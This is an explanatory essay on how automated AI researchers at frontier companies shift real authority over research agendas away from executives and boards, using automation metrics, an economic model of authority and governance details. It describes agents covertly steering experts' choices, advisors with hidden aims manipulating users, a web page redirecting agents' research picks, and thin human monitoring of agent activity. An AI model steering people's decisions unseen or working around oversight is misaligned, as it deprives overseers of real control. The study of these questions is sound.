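# Who decides what automated researchers work on, and how much power that gives them

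## Automated researchers and the choice of what they work on

An automated researcher is an AI system, or a group of them, that carries out research tasks with little human help. Frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) now use automated researchers for a large share of the work on their next models. Such systems may later do much of the research in other fields. Whoever chooses what they work on sets a research agenda, which is the questions an organisation works on, their order, and the resources each one gets. Executives, boards, governments and customers all have some claim to shape this agenda, and the AI systems themselves could come to shape it in practice.

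Automated researchers are agents, which are AI models that can write and run code, read files and start experiments without a new instruction for each step. An agent can also launch other agents and give them parts of a job. Most of this work happens in internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. The agents run on the company's R&D compute, which is the computing power it uses for research and for training new models rather than for serving customers.

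### One project from question to result

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses a project the company ran in spring 2026 that gives a fairly complete picture of what these agents do. The question was how to train a strong AI model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the weak model stands in for those people.

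In experiments of this kind, a weak model labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The measure of success is how much of the gap a method closes between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If those two scores are 60% and 80% (made-up numbers), a strong model that scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels has closed three quarters of the gap.

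Two Anthropic researchers worked on the problem for seven days and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it in parallel for five more days. They closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000, or roughly $22.50 an hour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas. Anthropic's agents designed every experiment themselves rather than following a set procedure.

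The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, so the agents had around seven times as much working time. The problem also suited them unusually well because, unlike in much research, a program could score every attempt, so an agent could find out whether an idea had worked without asking anybody.

### Four functions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes four functions that a company can pass to its agents. Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Execution means doing the work, such as writing code and preparing data. Review means checking the quality of the work and watching the agents for harmful behaviour. Authorization means approving or refusing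 steps that would do severe or lasting damage if the decision were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or loosening the controls on the agents.

Anthropic wrote of the weak-to-strong project that "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". That slightly overstates the human role, because the definition above counts choosing experiments as part of direction-setting. People picked the problem, and the agents decided how to investigate it, including which experiments to run. Authorization hardly came up, because an $18,000 experiment doesn't need a committee's approval.

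In the companies' wider research, agents have taken over execution more than any other stage, and they are starting to take over review. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. Its monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this means people review about 0.0001% of agent activity, or less. They infer that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions for review. Such small fractions are not necessarily alarming, since most sessions are presumably routine and the monitors exist to find the others, but they do mean that staff learn about their agents' conduct mostly through other AI systems.

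People still set the overall direction of research and authorize major decisions. OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that people still choose its research priorities, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic calls the remaining human contribution "research taste", the judgment of which problems are worth solving, and HotHardware reports that Claude still trails people there by a wide margin. That margin may not last. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

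Companies also have an economic reason to hand over more. A process runs no faster than its slowest stage, and Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make such a session five times as fast. That is an upper limit for a single session and a poor guide to research as a whole, where compute and failed ideas also cause delays. Still, each stage that a company automates makes the delay from the remaining human stages, direction-setting and authorization, more noticeable.

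The functions also affect one another. For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to higher-security environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra experiments fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only one week and one type of training, but the safety decision had in effect moved research capacity from Astra to other models. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

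### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most widely used scale for this comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The paper is modeled on O\*NET, a database that splits about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI split the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. Pistillo and colleagues write these levels as AL0 to AL5.

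| Level | Label | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
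| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct course, approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to build better ones.

Anthropic adopted the scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published on 17 September 2026 along with measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report (Soni, 2026), gives the main results for August. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of it, and none of the measured work is fully autonomous. Soni puts the share that Claude leads at 1% in March, and Pistillo and colleagues put it at under 1% in February,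 so by either account the rise to 26% took about half a year.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. This count is easier to interpret than the 26%, which is Anthropic's estimate of its own work on a scale that its inventors consider subjective. Dividing the work into tasks differently, or weighting those tasks differently, could change the percentage considerably. Soni also reports that Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made in August, or more than 21,000 actions.

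Under Epoch AI's definition, a person still makes the request, supervises and approves the result when an agent "leads" work at AL4, so an agent can lead a great deal of debugging without choosing a single research question. The 26% therefore doesn't support the conclusion Pistillo and colleagues draw from it, that companies are increasingly handing important high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment decisions, to agents. Their concern is reasonable, though, and Anthropic shares it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the risk that AI moves from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. A single percentage for all R&D work can't show whether that has started, because it combines choosing experiments with repairing scripts.

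OpenAI's September report instead compares agents' running time with human working time, both in eight-hour days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. By November the ratio was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The ratio measures effort rather than results, since an agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to it as one that succeeds. It also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in August at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day in November.

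Results are harder to measure. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. On that basis success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. (The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take.)

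OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. The rate for work that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For work of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied more by type of work than by length, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

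The most relevant evidence on who sets the agenda is a breakdown in the September report, in which OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. The first category, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure here because a one-sentence decision about what to study next can lead to thousands of lines of code.

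Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies they describe. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Outside access has so far helped only in part. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

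### Why automation raises a question of authority

In a company of human researchers, many people influence the research agenda, whatever the formal hierarchy. Researchers choose what to propose and what to put effort into. They can refuse a project, or leave and take their knowledge to a competitor. They publish, and they talk to colleagues elsewhere. An executive who wants a line of research has to find people willing to do it. Researchers' influence has limits, since junior staff mostly do what their managers ask and employers can restrict publication.

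With agents that follow instructions, the choice of what to research may no longer be spread across many people. In one future Anthropic describes, according to The Next Web, AI development is largely automated but humans still set the direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of an organisation of 100,000. Those 100 people would then choose what all of that work focuses on. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that with radically fewer human researchers, a handful of people who face few internal or external checks could end up deciding whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities.

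Agents can also refuse, since developers train their models to turn down some requests. But this is a weak substitute for refusal by staff. Copies of one model will tend to object to the same things, so in this respect 30,000 copies of Claude are more like one colleague than 30,000. The company that trains the model also has a large say in what it objects to.

Automation could also make an agenda easier to inspect. Agents leave extensive logs, and Chan and colleagues observe that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents, though it would be neither practical nor acceptable for human employees. A board with access to those logs could in principle know more about its company's research than any board did when the work was in people's heads. This advantage shrinks if agents also take over the upper layer of direction-setting. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may then lose track of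 which goals the agents are pursuing, why, and how.

The choice of what automated researchers work on matters partly because the order of research matters. Differential technological development is the idea of speeding up some technologies relative to others, typically so that protective ones arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. On this view, people can influence the order of inventions, which is a separate matter from the overall pace.

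Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting tools that predict when and how malicious actors might attack. If these tools arrive after AI systems that help people build biological or chemical weapons, there will be a period without that defence. The order can also change without anyone intending it. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, and automated researchers do best where a program can score every attempt. A company that puts its agents wherever they are most productive may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety.

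## Authority in name and authority in fact

Executives at frontier AI companies have formal authority over what their agents work on, meaning the recognised right to decide it. Real authority is effective control over a decision, whoever has the right to make it. In ordinary companies, different people often hold the two. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe shareholders with limited control over their board, a board that top executives may dominate, and executives who often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose. None of this requires anyone to break a rule, because the people further down know more about the projects and the people above them have sensible reasons to go along.

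The economists Aghion and Tirole turned this observation into a small mathematical model. We can use it to work out how an executive could lose control of a research agenda without anyone taking it from her, and when the loss would hurt her.

### The model

An executive and a subordinate have to choose one project from several, or none. At first the projects all look alike. Each would affect the executive's profit and the subordinate's private benefit, such as better career prospects or less work. For each of them, at least one project would be so bad that they don't want to choose blindly. Choosing none gives both of them zero.

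Both then investigate. With probability E, the executive learns what all the projects are worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e. Each can raise their probability by working harder, but the closer it is to 1, the more effort each further increase takes. The subordinate then tells the executive about whichever projects he likes, and she decides.

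If the executive is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is worth something to her and a blind guess isn't. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate's real authority is therefore the probability that his proposal prevails, (1 − E)e, even though the executive could overrule him at any time.

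How much this costs her depends on how well their interests agree. Aghion and Tirole write the agreement as α, a number above 0 and no higher than 1, and the subordinate's favourite project is worth αB to the executive on average. Leaving out the cost of effort, her payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where EB comes from the projects she picks herself and the rest comes from the projects she approves on the subordinate's word.

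### From a human team to agents

Suppose an executive oversees a human team, with E at 0.6 and e at 0.5 (all the numbers in this example are made up). Agents then take over the team's work. They investigate far more thoroughly, so e rises to 0.95, but they produce more than the executive can follow, so E falls to 0.05. The last row of the table adds a case in which she somehow keeps up with the agents.

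| Situation | E | e | Subordinate's real authority | Executive's payoff if α = 0.9 | Executive's payoff if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78B | 0.70B |
| Agents, executive falls behind | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86B | 0.50B |
| Agents, executive keeps up | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.94B | 0.79B |

When the executive falls behind, the subordinate's real authority rises from 0.20 to about 0.90, though nobody's formal powers change. The executive gains from this if α is 0.9, loses if it is 0.5, and breaks even at about 0.78.

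More capable agents benefit the executive at either value of α if she keeps up, but losing her own information hurts her. With α at 0.9, keeping up is worth only another 0.08B to her, so she is right to stop if it would take more than that in time and staff. With α at 0.5, keeping up is worth 0.29B.

This is why an executive may give up authority willingly. A small increase in E is worth (1 − eα)B per unit of probability, because her own choice replaces a proposal she would otherwise have approved. With α at 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that value from 0.55B to about 0.15B, so she has roughly a quarter as much reason to study the projects. Her reason to check proposals weakens as her agents get better and as she trusts them more.

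The right to overrule loses value too. If she gave it up, so that the subordinate's choice stood whenever he was informed, she would lose Ee(1 − α)B, because overruling him only helps her when both of them are informed and they disagree. Even with α at 0.5, this loss falls from 0.15B with the human team to about 0.02B with the agents she can't follow. Such an executive could hand over formal authority as well and hardly notice the difference. The calculation omits the fact that an executive who keeps the right can start paying attention again later.

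The executive also has to act on her estimate of α. If she thinks α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, she expects to gain 0.08B by letting E fall but actually loses 0.20B. With E at 0.05, she examines very few projects, so she may take a long time to discover her mistake.

There is some evidence that E is already falling inside the companies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of model-driven research, and that he barely looks at raw code. They also found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while human reviewers are leaving fewer comments per line. Comments per line is a crude measure, since cleaner code needs fewer comments, and executives never read much code.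 But executives depend on researchers to brief them, and a researcher who doesn't understand the work can only pass on what the agents reported.

### How well the model fits AI agents

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate is a person who strays from the executive's wishes because he wants something for himself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. People dispute that, but the algebra works either way, because α can fall below 1 for other reasons. The same work names two. First, a person can't write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Second, an agent draws on sources that the person instructing it never sees, and may act on information that person would have rejected.

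For AI agents, α partly measures how well people can express what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested this by giving one AI agent 13 choices that a person had already made and another agent instructions that the person had written. When an AI facing the same task wrote the instructions instead, the resulting agents were substantially more predictive than those with human-written instructions, and about as good as agents working from past choices. Part of the problem was therefore that people describe their own preferences badly. An executive trying to fit a research strategy into a page of instructions has a harder job than the people in that experiment.

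Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, gives an example of influence from a source the executive never sees. His group, Averroes Labs, wrote a public letter advising AI agents to choose their research projects by a weighted random draw. The group placed a link to the letter in the search results of about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction, and tested about 50 versions. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, changing only the title raised the share that followed the advice from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. The advice was harmless and arguably useful, but an outsider with a web page had changed how agents chose what to study, and an executive who saw only the agents' final proposals would have had no reason to suspect it.

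The model's account of motivation fits AI agents less well. Aghion and Tirole find two main benefits in giving a subordinate formal authority, and one is that he works harder when nobody can overrule him. An AI agent presumably doesn't investigate less because an executive might reject its proposal. Its e depends on its abilities and on how much compute it gets. So under the model, a company has less reason to give formal authority to agents than to staff, and the main remaining benefit is saving executives' time.

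Aghion and Tirole also assume that α is above zero, so approving an unchecked proposal always beats doing nothing. Pistillo and colleagues worry about proposals for which this would be false, such as a plan that steers a company toward the model designs that people would find hardest to monitor. If α were −0.5, the executive who had fallen behind would get about −0.40B by approving everything she hadn't checked, and 0.05B by refusing it. Refusing is better, but she would do it only if she knew that α was negative.

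Perhaps the biggest mismatch is in E. The executive's information is her own in the model, but in a frontier AI company much of it reaches her through other AI systems. If those systems share the agents' blind spots, she can feel well informed while E stays low.

Asking more agents may not help much, because agents tend to think alike. Averroes Labs also had 120 agents each pick a project in AI safety. Their picks overlapped about as much as if they had been spread evenly over 60 projects. When the same agents used the weighted random draw, the equivalent number was about 890. Fantl adds that people's choices vary far more than agents' do. An executive who sees many agents recommend the same project therefore learns less than she would if the same number of independent researchers recommended it.

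On the other hand, a company that trains its own agents can retrain them, as far as its methods work. Aghion and Tirole's executive mostly lacks this tool, since their model treats α as fixed, though they note that recruitment and training could raise it. The AI company's customers have less control because, as Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set*, they can adjust the instructions but can't undo the values that the vendor trained in. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after that training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. If agents come to do much of the research in other fields, the organisations using them may face the same limit.

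### The power to propose

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses which projects to mention. This alone gives the subordinate influence, even over an executive who studies every option in front of her, because she may know nothing about the options left out. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power both by winning decisions and by keeping issues from coming up for decision. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), worked out how much someone gains from being able to put a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to a vote.

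Imagine three directors voting on the share of R&D compute that their company spends on safety research. Their ideal shares are 20%, 30% and 40%, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their ideal. If a proposal fails, the share stays at its current 10%. If the directors could offer amendments freely, the board would settle on 30%, because a majority prefers 30% to any other number.

Suppose somebody else drafts the proposal and the board can only accept or reject it. A proposal of 11% passes unanimously, since every director would rather have 11% than 10%. A proposal of 49% passes by two votes to one, because the middle director's preferred figure of 30% is 19 points from 49% and 20 points from 10%. The same board, with the same preferences and full knowledge of both options, would approve 11% or 49% depending on who wrote the proposal.

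The drafter's power depends on what happens if the board says no. If the current share were 25%, only proposals between 25% and 35% would pass. A worse fallback gives the drafter more room, and having no plan is a poor fallback for a company with tens of thousands of agents waiting for work. An executive under that pressure may well accept the first reasonable plan, and an agent can have one ready in minutes.

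Park uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction to argue that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The voting example also points to a remedy, which is to let the people who decide amend proposals and demand alternatives. Doing so takes time and knowledge, so it gets harder as E falls.

### A trial with hidden preferences

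Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial for Anthropic, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. Participants had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms, then recommend expanding or ending it.

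*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts had to make, each between two defensible options. They chose whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to cover all member farms or only the enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. The final recommendation was a fifth decision. A separate coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received its assigned option in hidden instructions, which also required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its view if the data clearly favoured the other option.

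The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. Chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, so some of the analysts who agreed with the agent would have chosen the same option anyway. A better measure of the agent's influence is the effect of the coin flip, which changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. The effect would have been roughly the same if the agent had settled 72% of the choices and the analysts had settled the rest themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, (1 − E)e was about 0.72.

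The direct effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and wasn't statistically significant. But the four earlier choices had already shaped that recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from only the sides that coin flips had given the agent on those four choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance. This may be the most important result for an executive, because a person can make the final decision with little direct pressure from an agent and still reach the answer that the agent's earlier choices led to.

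Few analysts seemed aware of the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), no one guessed that the agent's views had been set beforehand.

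The agent had the advantage of speaking early. In 77% of the decisions, it stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of these analysts probably had no opinion yet. But analysts who already had a position still switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The trial probably overstates how much influence agents have in ordinary use, because the agent was instructed to take a side and the task was a single exercise with synthetic data. The analysts also knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years of experience or less. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the stakes were fairly low and the choices fairly neutral in values, and suspects that people are harder to sway on tasks that matter to them. An executive deciding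 where to put a billion dollars of compute would presumably think harder than an analyst doing an exercise about a fictional farm.

However, two other results suggest that the problem won't disappear outside the laboratory. Agents with no assigned side aren't neutral. In a check that KIberblick reports, such an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so a thousand teams using it could all lean the same way without anyone intending it. People can also follow advice that is plainly worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about everyday financial and emotional decisions. Advisors with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times, and most participants still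 called those advisors helpful.

People also have a good reason to listen to agents. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips decided what the agent favoured, not who had an agent, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. If it is even roughly right, though, the analysts were behaving like the executive with α at 0.9. They gave up some control over choices where either option was defensible in exchange for faster work with fewer mistakes.

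### Agents' judgment about experiments

The argument for deferring to agents on research direction depends on how good their judgment is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of that judgment. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two on eight unpublished AI research tasks. The model under test described experiments to a separate coding agent, which was the same in every run, and used the results to plan the next ones. It never wrote code itself. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used for AI research.

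The comparison group was 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same budget, and the best attempt became the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard, needing on average 2.3 times less computing time to match a given result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each model run cost about $282, including the chip, while a human attempt cost about $9,123. By this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

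The quality of the final results has grown much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. The models also had habits that a good supervisor would correct. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, while the strongest human experts measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. None of the 540 official model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either.

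TasteVal's tasks, like the weak-to-strong project, gave the models a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the advantage of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. More importantly for the research agenda, Jaffe and Sherburn supplied every problem, so TasteVal provides no evidence on whether agents can choose problems, though it is good evidence that they can choose experiments well once somebody has chosen the problem.

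An executive who sees that agents choose experiments well and efficiently is tempted to let them do so, and so begins to hand over direction-setting from the bottom up. Over many rounds, the agents' choices also determine which lines of work look promising and which quietly end, and this shapes the options from which she later picks the larger problems.

### Who sets the direction now

In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues concluded from public sources that people still set the higher-level directions at frontier AI companies, and that senior people and bodies, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still give the most consequential approvals.

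Data from ordinary use is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The sessions cover coding in general, and most ended before the sharpest growth in the companies' own use of agents. Transcripts also can't fully show where a plan came from, because an analyst who repeats an agent's argument in their own words looks the same as one who thought of it.

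Pistillo and colleagues see early signs of change in the weak-to-strong project, in the share of work that Claude leads, and in reports that agents are getting better at proposing experiments and at research judgment. The weak-to-strong project is solid evidence that agents now handle the lower level of direction-setting, at least on problems with a clear score. The share of work that Claude leads is weaker evidence because it includes routine work.

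They also point out that this share, averaged across a company, can hide a line of research in which agents lead every task, because people remain involved in most of the work elsewhere. This could happen without anyone announcing a transfer of authority. A team could let its agents choose one experiment after another until it no longer chose any itself, and the average would barely move.

Formal approval at the top wouldn't necessarily reveal such a change. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a person may sign off on a decision without really having made it, and they cite the 86% result as one reason. They propose testing approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many they reject. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as its agents take on more of the research, but it hasn't yet named those decisions. Even a good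 list of them would give the approvers only formal authority. Their real authority would depend on how much they knew about each proposal and whether they had seen any alternatives.

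## What executives and boards decide

Researchers at a frontier AI company might find a model design that is cheaper and more capable than the current one but whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, and somebody would have to decide whether to pursue it. OpenAI may have faced such a choice in 2026. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, mentions in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) a rumour that the company's Astra model uses a technique of this kind. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff in October, they wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describing their work on limits that several companies could adopt for hard-to-monitor designs. Balesni had discussed such commitments with board members and top executives.

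Staff, executives and directors all took part in that discussion, but an outsider can't tell whose decision it would have been. The table shows how a frontier AI company probably divides such decisions. It is partly inferred from ordinary corporate practice, because companies publish little about this.

| Level | Chooses | Approves | Mostly learns from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling shareholders | Directors | Mergers, changes to the company's charter | Nearly everything about research |
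| Board | The chief executive | Strategy, budgets, very large commitments | Research results, safety incidents |
| Chief executive | Overall priorities, the split between research and products | The largest training runs, major releases | Progress on individual projects |
| Chief scientist | Main lines of research | Large experiments | Most smaller experiments |
| Team leads | Projects within a line of research | Plans from staff and agents | Most of what agents do |
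| Staff | Problems to give to agents, results to follow up | Agents' output | What agents did between instructions |
| Agents | Methods and, increasingly, experiments | Other agents' work, when they act as reviewers | Priorities that people have set |

In the example, the board might approve a strategy of building cheaper models without discussing any particular design. The chief executive and chief scientist might then give the new design a large share of compute because early tests went well. A team lead might have run those tests months earlier without needing anyone's permission. By the time the board hears about the problem with monitoring, the company may already have a product plan that depends on the design.

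### Who divides R&D compute

How to divide R&D compute is probably the most important of these choices, because a line of research can't proceed without chips, however many people favour it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a 2025 interview that top executives settled the split between research and products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share. This is only one company's arrangement, and it may have changed since.

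Decisions by people below the executives also matter. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, researchers found other uses for the chips within a week, so executives evidently don't assign every chip themselves.

Executives' promises don't necessarily determine how compute is used either. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future AI systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Outsiders have had little chance to check such promises. METR planned to verify how much compute Anthropic gives to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check dropped out of the assessment partway through.

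Boards have more influence over how much compute a company buys than over how it is used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. He reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their successors, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Approving such a plan is a very large decision about research, but it leaves open which problems the agents study, in what order, and how much of the compute goes to safety.

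### A trust and seven founders at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with American regulators before such a sale, describes two bodies that together hold nearly all shareholder power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

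Buyers of the public shares will therefore lose any ordinary vote in which the founders' company opposes them, even if they all vote together. Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily in Anthropic, hold mostly non-voting shares.

A majority of Anthropic's seven founders must agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes. Otherwise, those votes are split in the same proportion as the votes of the public shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Four founders can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote, or two if only three founders remain at the company. The arrangement ends once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days.

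Shareholders don't vote on research projects, so the founders influence the agenda mainly through their jobs, which the special share protects. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, and several of the others help lead the company's research.

The trust has less direct influence over the research agenda. Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They influence the company by picking directors and giving advice. They also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to a lawyers' account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A merger would presumably qualify, but a decision to move a tenth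 of the agents from safety to coding might never reach the board.

The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, although trustees may need to be good at choosing directors more than they need to understand training runs. To change the research agenda, the trust would have to appoint directors who shared its view and wait for them to persuade or replace the chief executive.

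The trust does fill a gap in the law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. With the trust in place, people who don't profit from the company's shares choose most of the directors.

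In June, before the filing, however, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard Law School paper which found that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders will receive a special class of shares that can vote on a few limited matters, so they will have a small formal role in controlling the company as well as the informal influence that researchers have elsewhere.

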